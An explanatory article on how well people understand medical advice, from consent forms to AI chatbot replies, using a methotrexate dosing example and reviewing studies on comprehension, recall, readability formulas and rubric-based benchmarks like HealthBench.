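# Measuring what people understood from medical AI advice

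## What it means to understand medical advice

Medical advice tells people things like how to take a drug, which symptoms matter and when to phone a doctor. Understanding it means grasping it well enough to restate it, answer questions about it and use it correctly. Doctors, lawyers and ethicists have studied this for decades, mostly by asking patients what they understood from a consent form or a conversation in a clinic. People now also get medical advice from AI chatbots and, as with advice from a doctor, they can misunderstand a correct answer.

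A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what text comes next. The model builds its reply a small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the question and everything already in the conversation, so two people who word the same worry differently may get different replies. The company that runs the chatbot can store the conversation. An *output log* is the stored text of what the AI system said. A *full transcript* also includes everything the user wrote, but not what they thought while reading the replies.

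### The methotrexate example

Methotrexate is a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, severe psoriasis and some cancers. Arthritis patients take it once a week, which is unusual for a tablet, and some who took it every day by mistake have died. Imagine a chatbot that gives this reply to anyone who asks how to take it for arthritis:

> Take methotrexate once a week, on the same day each week. Do not take it every day. People have died after taking it daily by mistake. Your doctor will probably also want you to take folic acid every day to reduce side effects. Call your doctor right away if you get a new fever, signs of infection, easy bruising or bleeding that will not stop. Tell your doctor about new or worsening mouth sores, vomiting or diarrhoea. If you take too much methotrexate, call your doctor or go to the nearest emergency department right away.

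The reply agrees with the US Food and Drug Administration's current prescribing and patient information, *Methotrexate Tablets, for oral use* (2026). The recommended starting dose for rheumatoid arthritis is 7.5 mg once a week and the tablets contain 2.5 mg, so a new patient takes three tablets on one day and none on the other six. Fever and bruising are on the list because methotrexate can stop the bone marrow from making enough blood cells. The reply is correct but incomplete. For example, a real service would have to tell pregnant women that they must not take the drug for arthritis.

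Three people read this reply to the end and respond differently, though the output log is the same for all three. Doreen marks Monday on her calendar for methotrexate, plans to take folic acid every morning, and saves the clinic's number in case of fever. Imran understands that one medicine is weekly and the other daily but mixes them up, so he plans to take methotrexate every morning and folic acid on Mondays. Celia has the schedule right and could recite the warning signs, but she assumes they apply to people frailer than herself and plans to wait out any fever this winter, as she always has.

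Real patients have made similar mistakes. *High-Alert Medications*, a safety page for consumers, describes a man with arthritis who took a tablet every morning instead of every Monday as directed. A woman whose label called for three doses, twelve hours apart, kept taking doses for six days. Another man took many extra doses because his joints hurt. The European Medicines Agency's *PRAC recommends new measures to avoid dosing errors with methotrexate* lists misunderstandings of the schedule, along with prescribing and dispensing mistakes, as causes of daily methotrexate use, which has sometimes been fatal.

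Nobody knows how often patients accidentally take once-weekly methotrexate every day. The MHRA, the British medicines regulator, counted 11 reports of serious toxicity from this error between January 2006 and July 2020 in *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* (2020). That count includes only reported cases, and *FDA Labeling Change*, from the FDA's drug-safety monitoring programme, the Sentinel Initiative, lists the true incidence as unknown. The count also doesn't separate patients who misread a correct instruction from patients who followed a wrong one.

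### From the reply to the action

For someone to take the right medicine on a chatbot's advice, the chatbot has to give correct advice, and the user has to read it, understand it, remember it, judge that it applies to them, and act on it. Any of these steps can fail even if all the earlier ones succeeded.

Understanding a reply correctly does not protect the reader if the reply is wrong. For example, methotrexate for arthritis is normally taken once a week. Someone who reads "once a day" and plans to take it daily has understood the text, even though the dose is dangerous.

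Even when the reply is correct, the user may not read all of it. A reader who stops after the second sentence of the methotrexate reply gets the schedule but none of the warning signs. People skip even important text. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed one study in which 18% of clinical trial participants admitted they had not fully read the information letter.

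Imran read the whole reply but misunderstood it. His error is easy to make because the reply puts a weekly medicine next to a daily one, and the reader has to match each frequency to the right medicine. Accurate information can cause this kind of confusion. The MHRA reported that manufacturers were removing advice on dividing the weekly dose from methotrexate's product information because a European review had found that it confused people and could lead to errors.

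People can understand advice and later forget it. Doreen understands the reply on the evening she reads it, but she will be taking these tablets for months, perhaps alongside many others that she takes daily. To reduce the reliance on memory, the MHRA's approach is for pharmacists to write the day of the week on the package and for patients to carry a card with the day on it. A chatbot user can also reread the reply. These reminders help with the schedule, since someone about to take a tablet knows there is a schedule to check. They help less with the warning about fever, because a user who has forgotten that fever matters has no reason to look it up.

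Celia does not believe the advice is about her. *Beyond Cognition*, a paper on how emotional states affect competence to consent, quotes a case report on a patient who may have had a thorough intellectual grasp of the risks, benefits and alternatives. The clinicians who wrote the report argued that the information still could not have meant to her what it would mean to someone who believed it was directly relevant.

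Behaviour matters most in the end, but it is an unreliable guide to comprehension. A user who understands the advice may still not follow it, because the clinic does not pick up the phone or because they weigh the advice and decide against it. *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) begins with a 75-year-old woman who refuses the amputation of a gangrenous foot because she believes she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. Appelbaum would count her as competent even though she refuses, if she understands her condition, appreciates that she will probably die without surgery and can weigh the options. Someone else may understand nothing of what the chatbot produced and still take methotrexate correctly, only because a pharmacist wrote "Monday" on the box.

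### The terms

When terms are loosely defined, people disagree in how they judge patients. Appelbaum describes a study in which five physicians watched videotaped assessments and judged whether each patient was competent to decide about treatment. They agreed about as often as chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.14 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Giving physicians specific legal standards to judge by raised kappa to 0.46, which is still not high. Each term below names something a person could have while lacking some of the others.

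| Term | Meaning | In the methotrexate example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The information someone gave a person, whether or not the person took it in | The chatbot's reply, as it appeared on the screen |
| Recognition | Picking the right answer from options on offer | Choosing "once a week" over "once a day" and "twice a day" |
| Recall | Producing information from memory, without seeing it | Answering "once a week" the next day, with the chat closed |
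| Comprehension | Grasping what the advice means, shown by correct restatement, answers or use | Explaining which medicine is weekly, which is daily, and that mixing them up is dangerous |
| Application | Using the advice correctly in a situation it did not describe word for word | Leaving the tablets in the bottle when the joints ache on a Thursday |
| Appreciation | Seeing that the information applies to oneself and what follows from it | "If I get a fever, it could be this drug, so I ring the clinic" |
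| Perceived understanding | A person's own rating of how well they understood | Imran's sincere "yes, that was clear" |

Recall is what people most often mistake for comprehension. Imran can correctly remember from the text that one medicine is weekly and one is daily, and still be about to poison himself. A person can also understand something fully on Tuesday and forget it by Friday. Recognition is easier than recall because the right answer is already on the page, and with three options, a person who knows nothing will still guess correctly one time in three.

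Patients can understand medical advice without knowing much of the science behind it. An article on MDedge, a site for clinicians, uses antidepressants as an example. A patient doesn't need to know the details of the serotonin system, but should be able to say in their own words that the drug could cause manic-type symptoms and that they need to tell the doctor if it does. Likewise, an arthritis patient doesn't need to know which enzyme methotrexate blocks.

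Perceived understanding is easy to measure and easy to misinterpret. In an Argentine study that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska cite, 51.4% of trial participants rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but 14.3% of them scored high on an objective test.

The concept of appreciation comes from the law on who may decide about their own treatment. Appelbaum and Grisso (1988), in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment*, identified four skills in the legal standards: communicating a choice, understanding the relevant information, appreciating one's situation and its consequences, and handling information rationally. The questions Appelbaum later recommended to clinicians show the difference between understanding and appreciation. To test understanding, the clinician asks the patient to repeat in their own words what the doctor told them about the problem, the treatment and its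 risks. To test appreciation, the clinician asks what the patient believes about their own case: what is wrong with their health now, what treatment is likely to do for them, and what will happen if they are not treated. Celia would be able to restate what she was told but would have trouble with the questions about her beliefs.

These tests are meant to identify people who cannot make a decision. When the problem is appreciation, the cause is usually delusion or severe denial. Celia, by contrast, has made an ordinary mistake about whom a warning is for, which a competent adult could make about any piece of advice. The distinction between understanding and appreciation also applies to chatbot users, but a failure of appreciation does not show that they are incompetent.

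### Why consent ethics separates telling from understanding

Informed consent means giving people information about a treatment or study and getting their permission before going ahead. In its 1979 Belmont Report, the founding statement of American research ethics, a national commission divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness (HHS's *Read the Belmont Report*). The commission made investigators responsible for finding out whether subjects had understood the information, held that this duty grows with the risk, and suggested oral or written tests on occasion. British law has moved the same way. In a 2015 judgment quoted in *A reasonable patient*, by the doctors' defence organisation MDDUS, the UK Supreme Court held that doctors do not fulfil their duty by overwhelming a patient with technical detail or by routinely demanding a signature.

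Disclosure and understanding are treated as separate requirements because either can exist without the other, as Faden and Beauchamp (1986) pointed out in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*. A physician who needs an operation may already know all about it and can give informed consent without any disclosure. Faden and Beauchamp also cited a North Carolina statute under which a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the actual patient had not.

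Faden and Beauchamp concluded that "informed consent" has two meanings. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a person who substantially understands, and is substantially free of control by others, intentionally authorises a professional to do something. The second is consent that satisfies the institution's rules. Institutions tend to drift towards the second meaning because they can monitor what a professional does far more easily than what a patient understands. Faden and Beauchamp accepted that rules are necessary and proposed a way to compare them. Other things being equal, a better set of rules produces more autonomous authorisations, rejects fewer of them on formal grounds, and accepts fewer signatures from people who did not understand.

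In *Informed Consent* (2021), Millum and Bromwich argue against what they call the standard view, that patients must understand whatever doctors must disclose. They compare two cases in which a researcher tells a volunteer that a trial drug has risks A and B and may have unknown ones. In the first case, A and B are the only risks anybody knows about. In the second, the researcher also knows of risk C and conceals it. The volunteer understands the same things in both cases, but the consent seems valid only in the first. Millum and Bromwich infer that disclosure exists mainly to stop the person asking for consent from exerting a kind of illegitimate control. On their account, the volunteer needs to understand only that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. Someone who misses other items on the form may still consent validly.

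Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, finds that too lenient. Dougherty holds that consent also fails when the person was not in a good enough position to give it, and that being in a good enough position can require understanding the purposes, risks, benefits and alternatives. But Dougherty too treats the requirements as distinct. Some information falls under both, but each also covers information that the other does not.

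The dispute is about when consent is valid, meaning when it permits someone to do what would otherwise violate a right. Chatbot advice mostly raises a different issue, which is whether misunderstanding it will harm the person. Nobody needs Imran's permission for anything, but taking methotrexate daily will harm him whether or not anyone has wronged him. Even if Millum and Bromwich are right that a trial may enrol people who missed part of the disclosure, that doesn't show how much of a dosing instruction a person can safely miss.

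The MHRA tells methotrexate prescribers both to inform patients that taking the drug more than once a week can be fatal and to make sure, before prescribing it, that the patient can understand and comply with weekly dosing. New Zealand's regulator, Medsafe (2025), asks clinicians to check that patients, families and caregivers understand the schedule and know the signs of toxicity.

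## How much patients take in from consent disclosures

Most of the evidence about what patients understand comes from clinical trials. Everyone who joins a trial gets much the same disclosure before signing, so researchers know what each participant was supposed to learn and can ask about it afterwards. Many participants do not understand what they signed, though one widely quoted figure for how many is too high.

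### The main reviews

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies published up to October 2013. Some studies tested more than one group, so there were 135 data sets, ranging from 8 to 1,789 people. The review excluded patients with cognitive deficits and studies that tried to improve understanding, so its figures describe fairly ordinary patients and consent processes.

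| What participants had to know or do | Share who succeeded | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5% |
| The potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1% |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4% |
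| Their information was confidential | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7% |
| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4% |
| The trial was comparing treatments | 62.9% | 45.5–77.5% |
| The treatment might not work | 62.4% | 50.1–73.2% |
| Name at least one risk | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0% |
| What a placebo is (a dummy treatment) | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6% |
| Randomisation (chance decides who gets which treatment) | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% |

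About two-thirds of participants understood the risks, but little more than half could name one. The two figures come from different sets of studies, so the gap between them is only approximate. The second figure is more worrying for medical advice, because a methotrexate patient who knows that the drug "has risks" but can't name fever or bruising will not know when to phone the clinic.

Tam and colleagues used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true share differs from study to study and estimates the average. The confidence intervals describe the uncertainty about that average, so a new trial's result could fall far outside them. For randomisation, the interval runs from 41% to 63%, but single studies have reported 10% and 96%.

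Tam and colleagues also found no improvement on any item over thirty years. They offered four explanations: understanding has reached its maximum, trials have become harder to explain, investigators have not tried hard enough, or the analysis was too weak to detect a change. The first is hard to believe because some studies report scores above 90%. The data are not enough to distinguish among the other three.

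A newer version of this analysis exists, but it should not be used. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials*, reported on 117 studies and 22,118 participants, and put understanding of placebo at 4.8%. The editors of *PLOS One* retracted the paper in June 2025, and their notice, *Retraction* (2025), cites possible manipulation of the publication process and doubts about the validity and origin of the results. The placebo figure also looks wrong, because an average cannot be lower than every group in it, and the paper gives 24.9%, 43.4% and 64% for the three groups it forms by how developed the country is.

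Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed 14 studies, chosen from 4,263 search results, without averaging their findings. They accepted only studies that tested people's knowledge, rather than their impressions of it, and whose questionnaire they could read. Across these studies, the share of participants who understood that they could withdraw ranged from 63% to 100%. The range was 10% to 96% for randomisation and 7% to 100% for risks. They conclude that only a small minority of patients understood placebo, randomisation and risks. That is too strong, because their own table includes several studies in which most participants understood each of the three.

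Recall varies about as widely among patients consenting to ordinary treatment. Across 13 studies of medical procedures, from a search covering 1995 to 2013, the share of patients who could recall the potential risks and complications ranged from 21% to 86%. Here too, people remember the main point better than the risks. In *Effect of informed consent on patients undergoing gastrointestinal surgery*, 94.2% of 414 patients fully recalled their diagnosis and 81.6% their operation, but 55.6% fully recalled the complications.

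### Two numbers that people misuse

*Informed consent: how much and what do patients understand?* (Falagas, Korbila and colleagues, 2009) covers literature from 1961 to 2006 and reports how many studies found adequate understanding among patients. Understanding of a trial's aim was adequate in 14 of 26 studies (54%), of randomisation in 4 of 8, and of the freedom to withdraw in 7 of 16 (44%). For surgery, overall understanding was adequate in 6 of 21 studies (29%). Authors often write that only half of patients understand what they consent to, usually citing this review, but its percentages are shares of studies, not of patients.

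The share of studies that found adequate understanding can be very different from the share of patients who understood. Suppose ten studies test 100 patients each. In five of them 90 patients understand randomisation, and in the other five 60 do. A reviewer who calls understanding "adequate" when at least 80 patients in a study understand will report that half the studies passed, although 75% of all the patients understood.

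Tam and colleagues cite Falagas and colleagues as finding that around 50% of participants understood everything, as do Pietrzykowski and Smilowska. *Informed consent and clinical trials*, an article about placebo effects, correctly reports the figure as half of the reviewed studies. Tam and colleagues attribute their own higher figure of 75% to their choice of studies and statistical weighting, but the two figures aren't comparable because theirs is a share of participants.

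Another common claim is that patients immediately forget 40% to 80% of what clinicians tell them. Wolters Kluwer (2026), a company that sells patient-education material, repeated a version of it in July 2026. The claim goes back to a 2003 article by Roy Kessels of Utrecht University, *Patients' memory for medical information*. HealthDay's *Don't Forget What the Doctor Tells You* (2003) presented the article as new research and quoted only the top of the range, "as much as 80 percent". But the article was a review, and Kessels tested no patients for it. Its reference list includes work as old as *Patient information recall in a rheumatology clinic* (Anderson, Dodman and colleagues, 1979). The 40% and 80% figures come from earlier research, so the range is not a margin of error around one measurement.

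Individual studies land inside the range, near it or outside it, depending on what they count:

- Three studies from 1965 to 1976, which *Patient-Reported Use of Personalized Video Recordings to Improve Neurosurgical Patient-Provider Communication* cites, found that patients recalled 50% to 63% of their doctor's statements between five minutes and two weeks later.
- Researchers at Brown University found that patients remembered about 49% of decisions and recommendations, according to AARP's *Patients Can’t Recall Half of What the Doctor Said* (2018).
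- In *Does information structuring improve recall of discharge information?*, patients leaving hospital care immediately recalled 27.8% of what the physician had said, or about 10 statements out of 37.
- *What factors affect patients' recall of general practitioners' advice?* repeats the 40% to 80% claim and then reports that its own results did not bear it out. Patients who got four instructions could be expected to lose one or two of them.

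Much of the difference is probably due to how much the clinician said. The paper on video recordings also cites early research in which 81.8% of patients remembered everything when there were two statements, but only 3.0% did when there were seven or more. Some drop is expected because remembering all of seven statements is harder than remembering both of two. If patients remembered each statement independently, 81.8% for two statements would mean about a 90% chance of remembering each one, and at that rate about half of patients would remember all seven. The 3.0% figure corresponds to a chance of roughly 61% per statement if there were exactly seven, so adding statements seems to have made each one harder to remember.

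"Forgotten" may also be the wrong word, because a recall test can't show whether patients forgot the information or never learned it. AARP's article says, more carefully, that patients forgot or never learned roughly half of the essential information.

### Confident patients, and patients with the form in hand

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe an Argentine study by Bertoli and colleagues (2007) in which 105 adults in rheumatology trials filled in a questionnaire about the trial they had joined. About half had no more than elementary schooling, and 86 recalled reading the whole consent form. Of the 105, 54 (51.4%) rated their knowledge as high, but 15 (14.3%) scored high, so at least 39 overrated themselves by this measure.

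Participants understood some items much better than others. Most (77.8%) knew they could withdraw, but only 10% understood randomisation. Almost two-thirds knew they would not be told which treatment they were getting, but only 27.3% knew that the investigators would not know either.

The gap between the 51.4% of participants who claimed good knowledge and the 14.3% who had it depends on the cutoff Bertoli and colleagues chose for a high score. If they had also counted the 61 people in the middle band, 72% of participants would have had good knowledge, which is more than the share who claimed it. The lack of correlation between satisfaction and knowledge, which the paper reports in its title, does not depend on the cutoff in the same way.

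Other studies also found that patients' satisfaction or confidence exceeded their understanding. Pope and colleagues, in *Are subjects satisfied with the informed consent process*, surveyed 190 people from 14 Canadian trials. Of these, 98% were satisfied, but understanding of placebo ranged from 13% among eye patients to 49% among rheumatology patients. An infographic from the Joint Commission, an American body that accredits hospitals, describes phone interviews with 53 patients a day or two after discharge. More than 90% were confident in their knowledge, but their correct recall was much lower.

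In nearly all of these studies, people answered from memory. Ponzio and colleagues (2018), the only exception among the 14 studies in Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's review, let 60 Italian adults look for the answers in a consent form for multiple sclerosis trials. Everyone answered correctly about the freedom to withdraw. Correct answers about benefits ranged from 34.5% to 96.6%, which Pietrzykowski and Smilowska attribute to whether people had found the answer in the text. Correct answers about risks ranged from 6.9% to 100%.

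Forgetting could not have caused any of the failures in that study. Participants could only miss the passage or misread it, and finding it seems to have mattered a great deal. But moving the benefits to the first page would not necessarily bring every reader up to 97%, because people who are good at finding things in a long form are probably also good at understanding them.

### Why the rates vary so much

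On four of Tam and colleagues' items (the purpose of the study, its voluntary nature, the freedom to withdraw, and naming a risk), participants who had to answer in their own words did worse than those who picked from options. That fits with recognition being easier than recall, but the comparison is between different studies, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Even questions under the same label can test different things. The lowest figure for "voluntary participation" in Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's review, 53.6%, comes from a Korean study whose question was whether physicians should persuade patients to take part. Someone could get that wrong and still know they were free to refuse. Researchers can also mark people wrong on points where professionals disagree. In *Quality of informed consent in cancer clinical trials*, 75% of participants recognised that trials exist mainly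 to benefit future patients, but only 28 of the 61 providers (46%) did. A patient may miss that question because the doctor explained the purpose of trials wrongly.

Delay is the most obvious suspect. Some researchers tested people before they had signed anything, and others came back years later. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's figures for randomisation seem to fall as the wait gets longer:

| Who took the test | When | Understood randomisation |
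|---|---|---|
| Candidates for an HIV vaccine trial, US | Before consenting | 68–96% |
| Cancer patients, Sweden | Within two weeks | Over 80% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis patients, US | After 7 to 28 days | 50% |
| Heart, eye and rheumatology patients, Canada | After 2 months to 5 years | 20–66% |
| Parents of children in a trial, UK | Not reported | 75% |
| Rheumatology patients, Argentina | Not reported | 10% |

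But these studies asked different people in different countries different questions. With many more studies to compare, Tam and colleagues found that later testing was associated with lower scores on only two items, confidentiality and naming a risk, and not on randomisation. That makes some sense, because people can learn about a side effect and later forget it, whereas someone who never understood why doctors would let chance pick a treatment would do no worse on a later test.

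Understanding also varies a lot between groups of patients. In a malaria vaccine study in Mali, 85% of urban participants understood that taking part was voluntary, compared with 21% of rural participants. Across the studies Tam and colleagues reviewed, less educated participants did worse on randomisation, placebo, the nature of the study and the freedom to withdraw. Critically ill patients were less likely to be able to name a risk. The evidence on age conflicts. Tam and colleagues found that older participants did better on two items, but in the study of gastrointestinal surgery, patients over 50 recalled less than younger ones.

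A patient's answers may also depend on who asks the questions. If the trial's own doctor asks a patient whether she is allowed to leave the trial, she may say what she thinks the doctor wants to hear. Tam and colleagues suspected a related problem in poorer countries, where patients may not dare to refuse or withdraw for fear of their doctor's disapproval. They couldn't test whether the interviewer made a difference, because only 79 of the 135 data sets (58.5%) included information on whether the interviewers were investigators in the trial. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska misreport this figure, saying that in 58.5% of interviews the participants could not tell whether the interviewer was an investigator.

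Finally, a score after the disclosure reflects both what people learned from it and what they already believed, rightly or wrongly. *Factual understanding of randomized clinical trials* addressed this by giving the same questionnaire to 75 cancer patients in trials and to 107 who had never been in one. Without such a comparison, a score of 70% could mean that people learned a great deal from the form or nothing at all.

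### Does forgetting mean the consent was uninformed?

A patient who can't name any of an operation's risks a month after signing the consent form may have understood them when she signed. The validity of her consent depends on what she understood at that point.

*Informed Consent Prior to Coronary Angiography in a Real World Scenario* shows that a memory test can reveal little about the disclosure patients received. Coronary angiography is an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. In-patients in the study had a structured conversation with a trained physician beforehand, while out-patients had received their information several days earlier and less systematically. The researchers expected the in-patients to remember more, but found few differences between the groups. Fewer than half of the patients knew about obvious complications such as bleeding, although half had had the procedure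 before. Two patients said that nobody had informed them. Someone who saw only the patients' answers might conclude that the hospital had skipped the conversation.

Forgetting can't explain all of the poor results, because some researchers tested people soon after disclosure. In a South African vaccine trial, parents answered questions within an hour of the consent process. Of these parents, 79.2% knew the risks, 65.1% knew that taking part was voluntary and 51.3% knew the benefits. In the Malian study, which tested people within two days, 7% understood the side effects. The patients who recalled 27.8% of their discharge information had only just heard it. Some of them may have understood a point and forgotten it within minutes, but such brief understanding would have been of little use to them.

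A low score ten minutes after a consent disclosure is much stronger evidence that the original consent was poorly understood than a low score a year later. Medical advice is different because people have to use it later. Whether Doreen understood the fever warning on the evening she read it matters less than whether she thinks of it when she gets a fever in February. Testing her months later is therefore close to the right way to check whether she is safe, although it is a poor way to check whether she was informed.

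### What carries over to AI advice

None of these percentages can be applied directly to medical AI advice. Tam and colleagues' 54.9%, for example, does not estimate the share of chatbot users who can name a side effect. Half of the items in their table, such as placebo and randomisation, have no counterpart in a chatbot's reply about methotrexate. Trial participants also went through a formal process with staff assigned to explain things. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska think understanding is probably lower in ordinary care for that reason, but they present this as an assumption and call for studies to test it.

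The broader patterns are more likely to hold, because they concern how people read and remember medical information, whoever wrote it. Satisfaction and confidence are poor evidence of understanding. People can know the gist of the advice but miss the dangers. An overall score can hide an item that almost everyone got wrong, such as randomisation in Argentina.

Unlike a consent form, a chatbot lets users ask their own questions, which could help. Someone who asks only about mouth sores can get a short answer, and people remember short answers better. In Pope and colleagues' survey, 10% of participants admitted being afraid to ask questions. Some of them might have found it easier to type one, although none of these studies tested that. But people can only ask about gaps they have noticed. *Strategies for improving the quality of verbal patient and family education* describes a study of emergency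 patients in which about 78% had misunderstood at least one part of their visit and only about 20% reported any difficulty. Imran, who plans to take methotrexate every morning, thinks he has understood, so he has no question to ask.

Measurement is also harder because chatbot users ask their own questions. In a trial, everybody gets the same form and can take the same test. Two chatbot users may receive different advice, and one of them would lose points on a standard questionnaire for not knowing something the chatbot never showed them. The study of discharge information had this problem too, because physicians did not all mention the same things. It counted a patient's recall of an item only if the physician had mentioned it. Researchers can do this with chatbot users if they have the output log.

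Users can also reread the reply, which makes them more like Ponzio and colleagues' participants than like most of the others. A test from memory will underestimate what Doreen can do with the chat open, though she still has to find the right sentence, possibly far up a long conversation. A memory test remains useful for the warning signs, because she won't look them up if she has forgotten them.

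Usually no clinician is present either. In the survey of cancer trials, participants knew more when a nurse was present for the discussion, though the nurse may not have been the reason. A nurse can see a puzzled face, or ask Imran what he is going to take tomorrow morning. But clinicians are not a reliable safeguard. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska suspect that physicians seriously overrate how well their patients understand them, partly because they trust patients who say that everything was clear. A chatbot has the same weakness if it asks "Does that make sense?" and accepts a yes.

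## What a chat log can and cannot show about understanding

A company that runs a medical chatbot can store millions of conversations without ever testing what users understood. Judging their understanding from the stored text would save a lot of work. A short argument shows that this is impossible for individual users when the only text is the output log, which holds just the chatbot's side of the conversation.

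### The same reply, understood differently

Doreen, Imran and Celia read the same reply about methotrexate and came away with different plans. Any score computed from the reply alone is the same for all three, so nobody can use it to tell which of them is about to take methotrexate every morning. A better formula or grader would not help, because the differences between the readers are not in the text.

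Research on words for risk supports the premise that real people understand identical text differently, which invented patients can't establish. Webster, Weinman and Rubin (2017), in *How does the side-effect information in patient information leaflets influence ... expectations?*, surveyed 1,003 adults in England about an imaginary new drug. Half read that it could cause dizziness and half that it could cause kidney failure. When the label was "common (up to 1 in 10)", 45% thought they would be likely or very likely to get the side effect, 27% thought it unlikely or very unlikely, and 25% chose the middle option. Among the 506 who read the same words about dizziness, 46% thought it likely or very likely and 28% thought it unlikely or very unlikely.

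Some of that disagreement may reflect how lucky people expect to be rather than how they read the word. A person can know that one user in ten gets dizzy and still expect to be among the other nine, which is roughly how Celia thinks about fever. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed studies that asked people to put a number on the word itself. Individuals took "common", which means 1% to 10% on European drug leaflets, to mean anything from 10% to 100%, and "rare" to mean anything from 0% to 80%. Those extremes come from only four studies, and one odd answer can stretch a range, but even the average for "common" ran from 34% in one sample to 71% in another.

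Numbers help people judge risk, but many still get it wrong. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 patients on statins. Those who read "common" put the risk at 34.2% on average, while those who read the equivalent number put it at 8.1%. The meta-analysis *Words or numbers?* found a similar gap, of about 35 percentage points, across several studies. But among people who had received the number, between 9% and 50% gave the correct probability, depending on the study.

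### Predicting the average reader

A score could still help predict how many readers will understand a reply. Suppose 90% of readers understand one version of the methotrexate reply and 60% understand another. If a score reliably ranked the first version higher, a company would know which one to use.

The score would still be a poor guide to whether any one user understood the advice. If half the users got each version, the difference between the versions would account for 12% of the variance in who understood, and the other 88% would be among people who had read the same text. Researchers would also have to test readers to find out whether the score predicts average understanding at all.

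### Readability formulas

Readability formulas are the cheapest scores to compute. The Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, one of the most widely used, estimates the American school grade that a text calls for. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Biased Oracle*, give the formula along with four others:

> grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The methotrexate reply begins "Take methotrexate once a week, on the same day each week." This sentence has 11 words and 14 syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade level is 0.39 × 11 + 11.8 × 14 ÷ 11 − 15.59 = 3.7. That is well below the sixth-grade maximum that American health bodies recommend for patient materials.

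Changing it to "Take methotrexate once a day, at the same time each day" leaves it at 11 words and 14 syllables, so its grade is still 3.7, but an arthritis patient who obeys it could die. Imran was confused because there were two medicines with different frequencies, and the formula doesn't account for that either.

Readability formulas can also differ on which text is easiest. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025) compared human versions of biomedical texts with versions simplified by two language models. One of the models, QWen, scored easiest on Flesch-Kincaid, at grade 11.5 against 12.7 for the human versions. The human versions scored easiest on Dale-Chall, which counts words missing from a list of familiar ones, at 9.4 against more than 12 for both models.

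Readability formulas have some value because long sentences and unfamiliar words make text harder to understand. Yao and colleagues cite work in which simplifying patient materials to a lower grade level improved comprehension. They used five formulas as a proxy for how understandable GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 were when explaining a diagnosis, and found that both wrote at roughly a ninth- to thirteenth-grade level. That is a good reason to suspect the text is too hard. But Yao and colleagues caution that readability "cannot be directly equated with comprehension", and a grade level gives no estimate of how many patients would misunderstand the diagnosis.

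### Checklists and rubrics

The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT) is a checklist for rating a text. A rater agrees or disagrees with statements about the text, for example, that it uses everyday language or names at least one action the reader can take. The score is the percentage of applicable statements that the rater agrees with. The rater can notice problems that a syllable count would miss, such as an instruction buried in the middle of a paragraph.

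Readability scores often don't match expert judgments of how understandable a text is. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials* (Krenn, 2026) reviewed 31 studies in which language models simplified such materials, all of which used readability formulas. In six of them, experts also judged how understandable the results were, some using PEMAT, and Krenn could compare the two kinds of evidence in four of those six. Summed across the five models involved, readability improved on at least one formula in 24 of 25 analyses, but experts judged the text understandable in only 5 of 16. The numbers are small and the models are old, but these results make it hard to treat a lower grade level as proof of a clearer text.

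The 5 out of 16 is not a comprehension rate either, because none of the 31 studies asked laypeople whether they understood. Krenn calls this omission the review's most significant finding and argues that health professionals cannot reliably predict what laypeople will understand. The finding covers only patient education materials. Krenn excluded studies of discharge letters, radiology reports, consent forms and scientific papers, and some researchers have tested lay readers on those kinds of text.

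Developers mostly test chatbots with rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular question. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 and built with help from 262 physicians, contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The model being tested replies to the user's last message, and another language model decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The criteria cover things like facts the reply must include and jargon it should avoid, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

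According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not do. A conversation's score is the points earned divided by the most a reply could earn. Suppose the rubric for the methotrexate question awarded 10 points for stating that the dose is weekly and 7 for telling the user to call a doctor about a fever, and deducted 4 for unexplained jargon. The reply would earn all 17 points in both Imran's conversation and Doreen's.

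A criterion about jargon is a physician's prediction about readers. The prediction may well be good, but no reader takes part in the grading. The same is true of the other qualities that model graders assess in medicine. The scoping review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) lists completeness, relevance, safety, usefulness and clear presentation among these, and defines each as a quality of the output.

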